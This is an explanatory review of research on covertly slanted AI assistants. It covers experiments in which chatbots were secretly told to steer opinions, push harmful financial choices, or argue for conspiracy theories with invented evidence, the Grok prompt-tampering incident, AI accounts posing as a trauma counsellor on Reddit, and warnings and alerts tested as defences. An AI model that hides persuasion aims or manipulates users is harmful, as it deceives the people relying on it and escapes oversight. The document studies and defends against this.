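In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it, and then revised it. The table shows how people changed their plans after using a chatbot slanted towards the other party, in percentage points of the budget:

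| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are simple before-and-after changes. Compared with the changes among people who used the neutral version, the Democrats' changes were statistically significant for education and veterans, and the Republicans' were significant for education and public safety.

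Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a partisan version said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between these people and the rest, and concluded that recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 100 people noticed the bias, and they were split between two parties and two slants. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and this study could easily have missed a difference of that size. People also judged whether the chatbot was biased after it had influenced them, so those who noticed may have differed from the others in other ways.

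The partisan versions differed from the neutral one in framing, but not noticeably in persuasion techniques. The conservative version talked more about security and safety, and the liberal version more about fairness and the economy. Participants mostly encountered this framing while asking for information. In the first task, about 81% of opening questions asked what the policy was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the chatbot's opinion.

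The experiment used topics on which few people have firm views, required at least three messages on each, and measured opinions immediately afterwards.

### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can be slanted even if no one who controls the assistant wants it to be. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed in about 26% of cases.

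Some of these differences are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, the labelling model matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15% of pairs would differ even with faithful summaries. The true figure is probably lower, because wording that causes an error on a review may cause the same error on the summary.

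The researchers then tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. They picked summaries that had wrongly made a neutral or negative review sound positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The paper's abstract reports this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

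No participants read an accurate summary, so some of the gap may be due to brevity. The purchases were also hypothetical. A reviewer objected that human summarisers might change the tone just as much. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they had not tested this, but replied that companies use language models at a scale where human summarisers are impractical.

The summaries in the experiment were also unusual. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, found that only about 4% of product-review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth. If 4% of summaries each raised purchases by 32 points, they would raise purchases overall by only about 1.3 points, and the summaries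 that toned down praise might cancel out even that increase. The 32-point figure is better evidence of what a controller might achieve by slanting the summaries of one particular product.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The researchers in these experiments chose the slanted subject, and participants had to discuss it or read about it. Outside a laboratory, people choose what to ask an assistant, and most of their questions have nothing to do with a controller's goal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's strong persuasive results in studies have not carried over to the real world. That is some evidence against large effects, though successful hidden steering would be hard for outsiders to see.

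Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly tested whether covert persuasion by AI changes people's political views, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They begin with a clumsy real example. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Someone steering a chatbot more subtly would wait for a conversation where the subject was relevant.

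The researchers built their own assistant, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web, read files and talk aloud. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks, so that they would get to know it. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

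- 1,422 people used a slanted assistant for eight weeks.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant throughout.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have fixed views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. The slanted assistant argued against each participant's existing view. It was secretly instructed to wait for a natural opening and add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation, and to leave the subject alone if no opening came.

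All three groups received $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. At the end, 81% of each group answered three questions about basic income.

The slanted assistant moved opinion by 0.034 SD in the direction it argued (95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. Eight weeks of hidden steering would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

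### How much of the weakness was rarity

Many people given the slanted assistant hardly encountered its slant. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of this group. The researchers then gave all groups a daily economics news item and some suggested questions about money, to create more openings for the subject. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the slanted-assistant group. The subject came up in about 3.4% of all the group's conversations with the assistant.

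An average over everyone therefore understates the effect on the people whom the message reached. Assume that the hidden instruction changed nobody's opinion unless the assistant actually argued its side to them. Then:

average effect on the whole group = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Having the slanted assistant made people who answered the final survey 51 percentage points more likely to hear its side argued. This is less than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those reached. The researchers estimate 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136.

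If the message's rarity had been the only problem, the people it reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, as they did in the open conversation, and the whole group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that, so the message had little effect even on the people it reached.

One reason is probably that the assistant said little about basic income. In a typical conversation where the slanted assistant raised the policy, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rises with the number of checkable claims, and one or two sentences cannot hold many. The assistant also tended to acknowledge the benefits of basic income before criticising it, which may have made the criticism less persuasive.

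Timing may be another reason, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the slanted group had heard the argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among those whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the results and participants' behaviour determined who was in this subgroup.

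The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small. If 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect lasted a month, as with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to between 0.13 and 0.15. Compared fairly, open argument might therefore have about twice the effect of a hidden remark on those who heard it, rather than five times.

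Repetition did not seem to strengthen the slant's effect. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the slant did not shift their views any further. However, 1.87 conversations in eight weeks is still very few, so this result provides little evidence about an assistant that brings up a subject every day.

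### Whether users noticed

Users of the slanted assistant rated it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and 0.13 points more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also about 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. All four differences were barely statistically significant. The open chatbot was far more obvious, scoring 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on trying to persuade, compared with 0.13 SD for the slanted assistant.

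Velez and colleagues argue that a company that secretly steers its users may drive some away. But users of the slanted assistant trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The researchers were paying everyone to keep talking, so the message counts are a poor test of whether people would have left. The stated reluctance is a better sign of a commercial cost, though a small one.

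The slightly higher average rating for bias could also come entirely from a few users who noticed the slant, while most suspected nothing. If so, the typical user leaving is a smaller risk to the controller than one of those few publishing the conversation.

### Reasons the result might be too high or too low

The experiment probably made hidden steering easier than it would usually be. Views on basic income were easy to shift, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the assistant and added features that directed conversations towards economics. At the pace before they added those features, reaching as many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

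Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers changed only the system prompt. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or an outsider could plant slanted material in the sources it searches. Participants had used the assistant for only a month. The researchers had also warned them that they might see persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

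The assistant in this experiment was always slanted against the participant's existing view. An assistant that reinforced people's views, or spoke mainly to the undecided, might meet less resistance. The experiment also tested only added arguments, not omissions, which are harder for users to notice.

### Asking about the slanted subject

Most importantly, the main experiment did not test what happens when the operator asks about the subject on which a controller has slanted the assistant. The slanted assistant had to find a chance to mention that subject in a conversation about something else. When a person asks which of two products to buy, or whether to grant a claim, they have already raised the subject and want a full answer.

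Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test on the same platform that came closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction told it to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and about 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

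These results put the main finding in a different light:

| Situation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Hidden remarks over eight weeks, everyone assigned | 0.034 SD |
| Hidden remarks, people reached (estimate) | 0.07 SD |
| Hidden remarks, people reached, with an opening in the past day (estimate) | 0.14 SD |
| Hidden slant on a subject people were asked to discuss | 0.17 SD |
| One open attempt to persuade | 0.36 SD |

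The comparison is rough, because social media and basic income are different subjects and the researchers had not preregistered the social-media test. It still suggests that a hidden slant has much more effect when the conversation is about the subject of the slant.

Shopping is a cleaner example because a customer asks for a recommendation and then acts on it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

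| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

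The last column is an average accuracy score. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, and people who reported no bias score zero.

Telling the chatbot to hide its aim roughly halved its effect, from 39 points above the search page to 18. This supports Velez and colleagues' view that a controller has to trade influence for secrecy. But 18 points is still a large shift, and only 15% of the people who talked to this version reported any bias.

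Most participants did not care much which book they got. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar instead, between 61% and 70% took the money. People may be harder to steer when more is at stake than a book they barely want. Most of those who had wanted their book kept it even after learning about the promotion, and the share keeping it fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

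Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied whether an assistant could move people towards harmful choices in imaginary scenarios. In each of three scenarios, about either money or emotional problems, their 233 participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, then discussed them with an assistant. When the assistant had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, people moved towards harmful options in about 60% of the financial cases. When it aimed to serve the user's interests, they did so in 28% according to the results section and 36% according to the abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%, respectively.

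Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not reliably increase these figures, so the hidden aim was enough. Between 76% and 87% of people still found the manipulative assistants helpful, depending on the version and the kind of problem. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the assistant with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29% of those whose assistant also used the tactics.

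How often people ask about a slanted subject therefore matters. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about one in 10,000 American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation. But a voter needs to ask only once to get a slanted recommendation. If such requests were spread evenly over users who each held ten conversations a week, about 1% of users would make one within ten weeks. A controller trying to influence an election would reach few voters this way, but it would reach them while they were deciding.

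When a Nevada referee uses an assistant at work, the relevant subject comes up in every case. Any slant only has to affect the referee until they sign the decision, rather than stay in their memory for weeks. Nobody has yet run an experiment like Velez and colleagues' in an office where people decide real cases with an assistant's help.

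## The argument that this makes misuse easier

Anyone who gains from an operator's decisions has a reason to slant the assistant that the operator consults. The argument that AI assistants make such misuse easier has five premises:

1. Operators assume that the assistant has no stake in the answer.
2. Somebody who does have a stake can shape its output.
3. Operators do not notice the slant or correct for it.
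4. The slant changes beliefs or decisions enough to matter.
5. Operators who feel less responsible check less, and the controller becomes harder to trace.

"Easier" means easier than older ways of influencing people, such as buying advertisements or bribing an official. The argument fails if the second, third or fourth premise is false. The first and fifth matter less, because a slant could still change decisions even if operators suspected a motive or felt fully responsible.

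### Whether the assistant has to look neutral

AI companies promote the first premise themselves. About six months before the 2026 midterm elections, company officials told NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, that they design their models to be neutral and train them to resist manipulation. Other controllers can benefit from this reputation too, such as an agency that adds its own instructions to a well-known model.

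AI's reputation for neutrality may matter less than it seems. After Costello's first study of AI and conspiracy beliefs, people often suggested to him that AI was persuasive because it seemed free of human bias. Nautilus reports that a follow-up study did not support this explanation. That study appears to be *Just the Facts*, in which disclosing the AI's goal had no clear effect, but the test was too weak to settle the question.

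If perceived neutrality makes no difference, misuse is easier than the argument implies, because whoever controls the assistant doesn't need people to think it is neutral. Telling operators who controls it would then do little to protect them.

### Insiders, deployers and outsiders

The second premise has the most direct support. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok posted replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

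xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and xAI promised new checks on its employees. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. If xAI's account is right, one change by an insider was enough to alter what Grok told the public.

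An organisation that deploys somebody else's model can also shape the model's answers. In August 2025, Truth Social, the social network run by Donald Trump's media company, added an AI search tool that uses technology from Perplexity. Axios put seven questions to this tool and to Perplexity's public website, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election (*Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, 2025). Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for every answer on Truth Social. The public site drew on a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, and shared none with the Truth Social tool.

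Perplexity said that any limit on sources would come from Truth Social. Truth Social had not announced any limit, and its owner did not reply to Axios. When a reporter for CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) asked the tool for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources it cited were from Fox News.

However, Axios found that most of the answers were similar on both sites, so a narrow choice of sources does not always slant the answer. Truth Social's users may also expect a conservative outlook. The site's audience is small, with 22.5 million visits in March 2026 compared with 4.4 billion for X.

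Outsiders have less control, because they can change only what an assistant finds when it searches. NOTUS reported that American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates, began a serious effort in 2025 to publish its findings where chatbots would pick them up. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes campaigns starting to tailor their websites for the same purpose.

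Such material appears to reach voters. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* covers a study that the marketing firm Evertune did for a Democratic-aligned public relations company. When researchers asked about Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly drew on the campaign pages of Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. Across all answers in the study, though, chatbots mostly cited news coverage.

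Gehrke found in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* that AI answers about the Democratic candidate Jasmine Crockett regularly drew on right-leaning sources such as Fox News. Answers about her rival James Talarico did so about a third as often. Gehrke suspects that right-wing sites worked harder, or at least more successfully, to get stories about Crockett into AI search. The citations are consistent with this but cannot show what anyone intended.

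Publishing a clear account of a candidate's policies is ordinary campaigning, and it may make a chatbot's answers more accurate. But when a chatbot repeats claims from Ossoff's website, voters have to check the citations to learn whose claims they are, which would be obvious on the website itself. A voter who also sees the website may take the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation.

Rival campaigns can publish competing material, which limits what any one campaign can achieve. American Bridge's president told NOTUS that "nobody has written that playbook yet". An insider who changes an assistant's instructions faces no such competition, so the second premise is stronger for makers and deployers than for outsiders.

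### Whether operators catch the slant

People noticed Grok's slant within hours because it turned up in answers about baseball. But this case is a poor guide to how often people detect slants, because a slant that nobody noticed would not have made the news.

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. This is a good reply to the third premise when the chatbot is public, but a weaker one when an assistant works on confidential files, because outsiders can't see the files or the answers.

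Another objection is that people are not especially gullible. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's influence on elections, cites a meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. The meta-analysis found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that they err by being too sceptical of true news.

The evidence on AI assistants is less encouraging. Planted errors misled physicians even though they had training and other sources, and people without feedback followed an always-wrong assistant as readily as an always-right one. One reason for the difference may be that readers can dismiss a news story, while an assistant can answer their doubts. People may also voice fewer doubts to a machine. Tomaino argues that whether people adopt AI's biases depends partly on how they respond to AI, not only on how persuasive its arguments are.

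### When a model promotes a conspiracy theory

The fourth premise needs evidence that an assistant can move people towards a conclusion that the facts do not support. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI, and rated it again. The researchers had told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

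The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models, with explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief for all but one of the models:

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
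| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was on average about as effective at promoting a theory as at arguing against it, but arguing against a theory more often produced a very large change. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

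Participants could not tell from the AI's manner that it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted the theory about as unbiased as the one that opposed it, and they thought its arguments were better. They may have liked it partly because it supported an idea they already found half plausible. When researchers pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side, the AI that opposed the theory got better ratings overall. So it isn't clear that people prefer a misleading assistant, but they don't seem to penalise one much.

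The accuracy instruction reduced the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. The share of false claims in arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

In the remaining 85%, the model kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction, even though nearly all its claims were now true or at least not clearly false. Costello and colleagues suggest that it misled people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An operator who checked such an argument sentence by sentence would find little wrong with it, just as with a summary that leaves out a document.

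When the researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. The other three models argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of cases. GPT-5.2's results show that a maker can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse by others.

Corrections also worked. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants what had happened, and an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants heard the correction immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false. People misled by a hidden slant get no such correction because nobody knows they need one.

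Changes in belief did not fully carry over to what people would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI promoted the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and no increase was statistically reliable. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about damaging their reputation by spreading something false. An official signing an ordinary ruling has less reason to worry about that.

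These experiments show that a model that complies with a request to persuade can strongly influence people who are undecided and ready to talk. The participants had chosen theories on which they had no firm view. The experiments did not test whether a hidden slant in an answer to another question would also influence people.

### Why sceptics expect little effect

Sceptics mostly accept that AI is persuasive in experiments, but they object that researchers pay people to have the conversation, while a campaign has to win their attention. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but modest for a technology that can write a message for almost nothing.

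Campaigns that reach people often fail to persuade them. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the effect was minimal.

Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms and found no sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost heavily. If the ads had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an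 hour or more, or two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

Foreign governments have apparently been no more successful. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five. Some used AI to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

Linch (2026) reaches a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch's best guess is that AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting attention. Linch gives more weight to AI's modest visible impact than to the experiments.

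Some experiments have measured actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the preprint of the study that pitted AI against elite debaters, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Linch objects that the donations were fractions of a pound. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects when AI tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to do things such as signing a real petition. These results answer the complaint that persuasion experiments measure only stated opinions, but the participants had still agreed to the conversation.

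The election result is weak evidence for the sceptics, because AI-generated ads are not conversations and Republicans might have done even worse without them. The text messages and influence operations are stronger evidence, and they support the view that most people ignore AI persuasion they did not ask for.

When people do offer their attention, AI may also persuade them outside the laboratory. Linch describes an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed someone's mind. They also lied freely, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.

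Some voters now take their questions to an assistant on their own initiative. The New Republic describes a Californian who uploaded a ballot to Claude, asked which candidates matched his values, and finished in half an hour. A woman in Los Angeles County asked it whom to vote for. Such requests are still a small share of assistant use. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

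*Don't Panic Yet* also gives a reason to take slanted answers more seriously than slanted ads. It points out that people changed their beliefs at once when they heard that Queen Elizabeth II had died or that Russia had attacked Ukraine, because they trusted the journalists and the reports agreed. An assistant asked for facts is in a position more like a journalist's than an advertiser's. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against the idea that AI will let campaigns persuade a reluctant public, but a weaker one against the idea that a controller can mislead people who come to an assistant for an answer.

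### Responsibility and tracing the controller

The fifth premise is the least secure. The evidence that accountability affects checking comes mainly from students using simple flight aids, and fear of blame might keep operators careful anyway.

Some evidence suggests that controllers are hard to trace. xAI knew almost to the minute when somebody had changed Grok's prompt, but did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In the Truth Social case, Perplexity pointed to its customer, which did not comment. A controller who gives only a vague goal, like the participants who set a dial towards profit, may also find the result easier to disown.

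However, outsiders could not identify who was responsible because companies control the records and choose what to disclose, not because of how operators feel. A referee who felt fully responsible for a ruling would be no better able to find out who had edited the assistant's instructions, though a more careful referee might be more likely to notice a problem and report it.

Software can also make a controller easier to trace, since a change to a prompt may leave a dated record and a cash bribe may not. The record helps only if somebody has a reason to look for it and the power to demand it. A controller who works through an assistant is therefore probably hidden quite well from operators and the public, but less well from a prosecutor.

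### From voters to office work

The sceptics' best point is that most people never give AI persuasion their attention, but this hardly applies to an office where staff consult an assistant on every case. The text-message campaign gives a rough idea of how much attention matters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If support among those who replied had risen by 21 percentage points, the shift in a hypothetical vote after one open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, support among all the targeted voters would have risen by 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 points.

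Suppose a slanted draft had a tenth of the effect of that open conversation. Because a referee reads every draft, slanted drafts would change about 2.1 rulings in 100, nearly six times the shift in the campaign. Votes and rulings are different, and the one-tenth is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a much weaker influence can have a larger total effect if everyone encounters it.

A second difference is that most officials have no settled opinion about a new case. Party loyalty protects voters against political arguments, but a referee meets each worker and employer for the first time. The controller may also need to change fewer decisions, because an employer saves money on every claim that a referee wrongly denies, while a few dozen votes seldom decide an election.

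Other features of office work protect against a slant. A referee has the file, legal training and two opposing parties who may point out mistakes. These are better protections than a voter has when reading about an obscure ballot measure. How well they work depends on whether the referee has time to use them.

One case shows that interested parties try to influence professionals through the software they use at work. Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records to doctors, solicited and received nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe that company's extended-release opioids, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). Drug companies helped set the criteria for when alerts appeared, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement,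 resolves kickback allegations* adds that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced that Practice Fusion had admitted taking kickbacks in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. The case is a workplace example that supports the second premise, because an outsider paid the software's maker to build the outsider's interests into a tool that doctors used while treating patients. It is not direct evidence for the fourth premise, since taking a kickback is illegal whether or not it changes any prescriptions.

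Practice Fusion's alert worked without a language model, so this kind of misuse was possible before AI assistants. An assistant, however, can slant a whole summary, in different words for each patient. Investigators could compare a fixed alert's criteria with medical guidelines, but to find a slant in thousands of summaries, they would have to compare many of them with the patients' records and show that the omissions favoured one company.

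## Safeguards and how well they work

Investigators can compare an assistant's summaries with the records afterwards, but this comes too late for the patients or claimants already affected. Other safeguards try to prevent the harm by warning the operator, changing how the assistant presents its advice, or making the controller disclose what it has done. A law can require any of these.

A good safeguard helps operators reject more of an assistant's wrong answers without trusting its right ones less. A trial can show this only if it includes both good and bad advice, and some of the most encouraging trials included only bad advice.

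### Warning people beforehand

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on a simple visual task. Participants classified tissue samples from imaginary patients as healthy or diseased, according to which of two colours of cell was more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off for another 25 samples. These were the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

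| Experiment and what participants learned | AI on | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
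| 3: same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The evidence is weak, because the two informed groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly. The general warning reduced errors by about 13 points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third, where warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people working without AI.

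Warned participants did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right. This is weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad, because they could classify most of those samples without help, so ignoring the AI would have hurt their accuracy little. A referee with a long file to review has more to lose by ignoring good advice.

Warning people that an AI can be set up to persuade them may protect them more than warning them that it makes mistakes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. An AI then tried to change participants' views on housing policy (1,992 people) or on one of 15 other political topics (1,216 people). Across both studies, the warnings reduced attitude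 change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

The true reduction may be smaller. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed about 2 points out of 100, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and neither is clearly the right one.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning said that bias can creep in despite the designers' efforts, and it had almost no effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, said that somebody might have told the AI to persuade. That difference may matter more than whether the warning says which way the AI leans. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, telling participants the direction made no detectable difference, perhaps because they could see it once the AI began to argue.

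Participants' trust in generative AI barely changed after the warning, which Orchinik and Rand take as evidence that the warning did not make people distrustful in general. However, the AI tried to persuade participants in every conversation, so the study could not test whether the warning would also lead people to reject disinterested advice. Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people accept, as Jones and colleagues' results showed. Orchinik and Rand call for tests of whether people still benefit from accurate AI after a warning.

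Research on misinformation gives some reason for optimism. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which showing people weakened examples of manipulation beforehand made them more discerning without making them generally distrustful. It also cites five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

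### Alerts during the conversation

An alert can also appear while an assistant is steering someone. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing people towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

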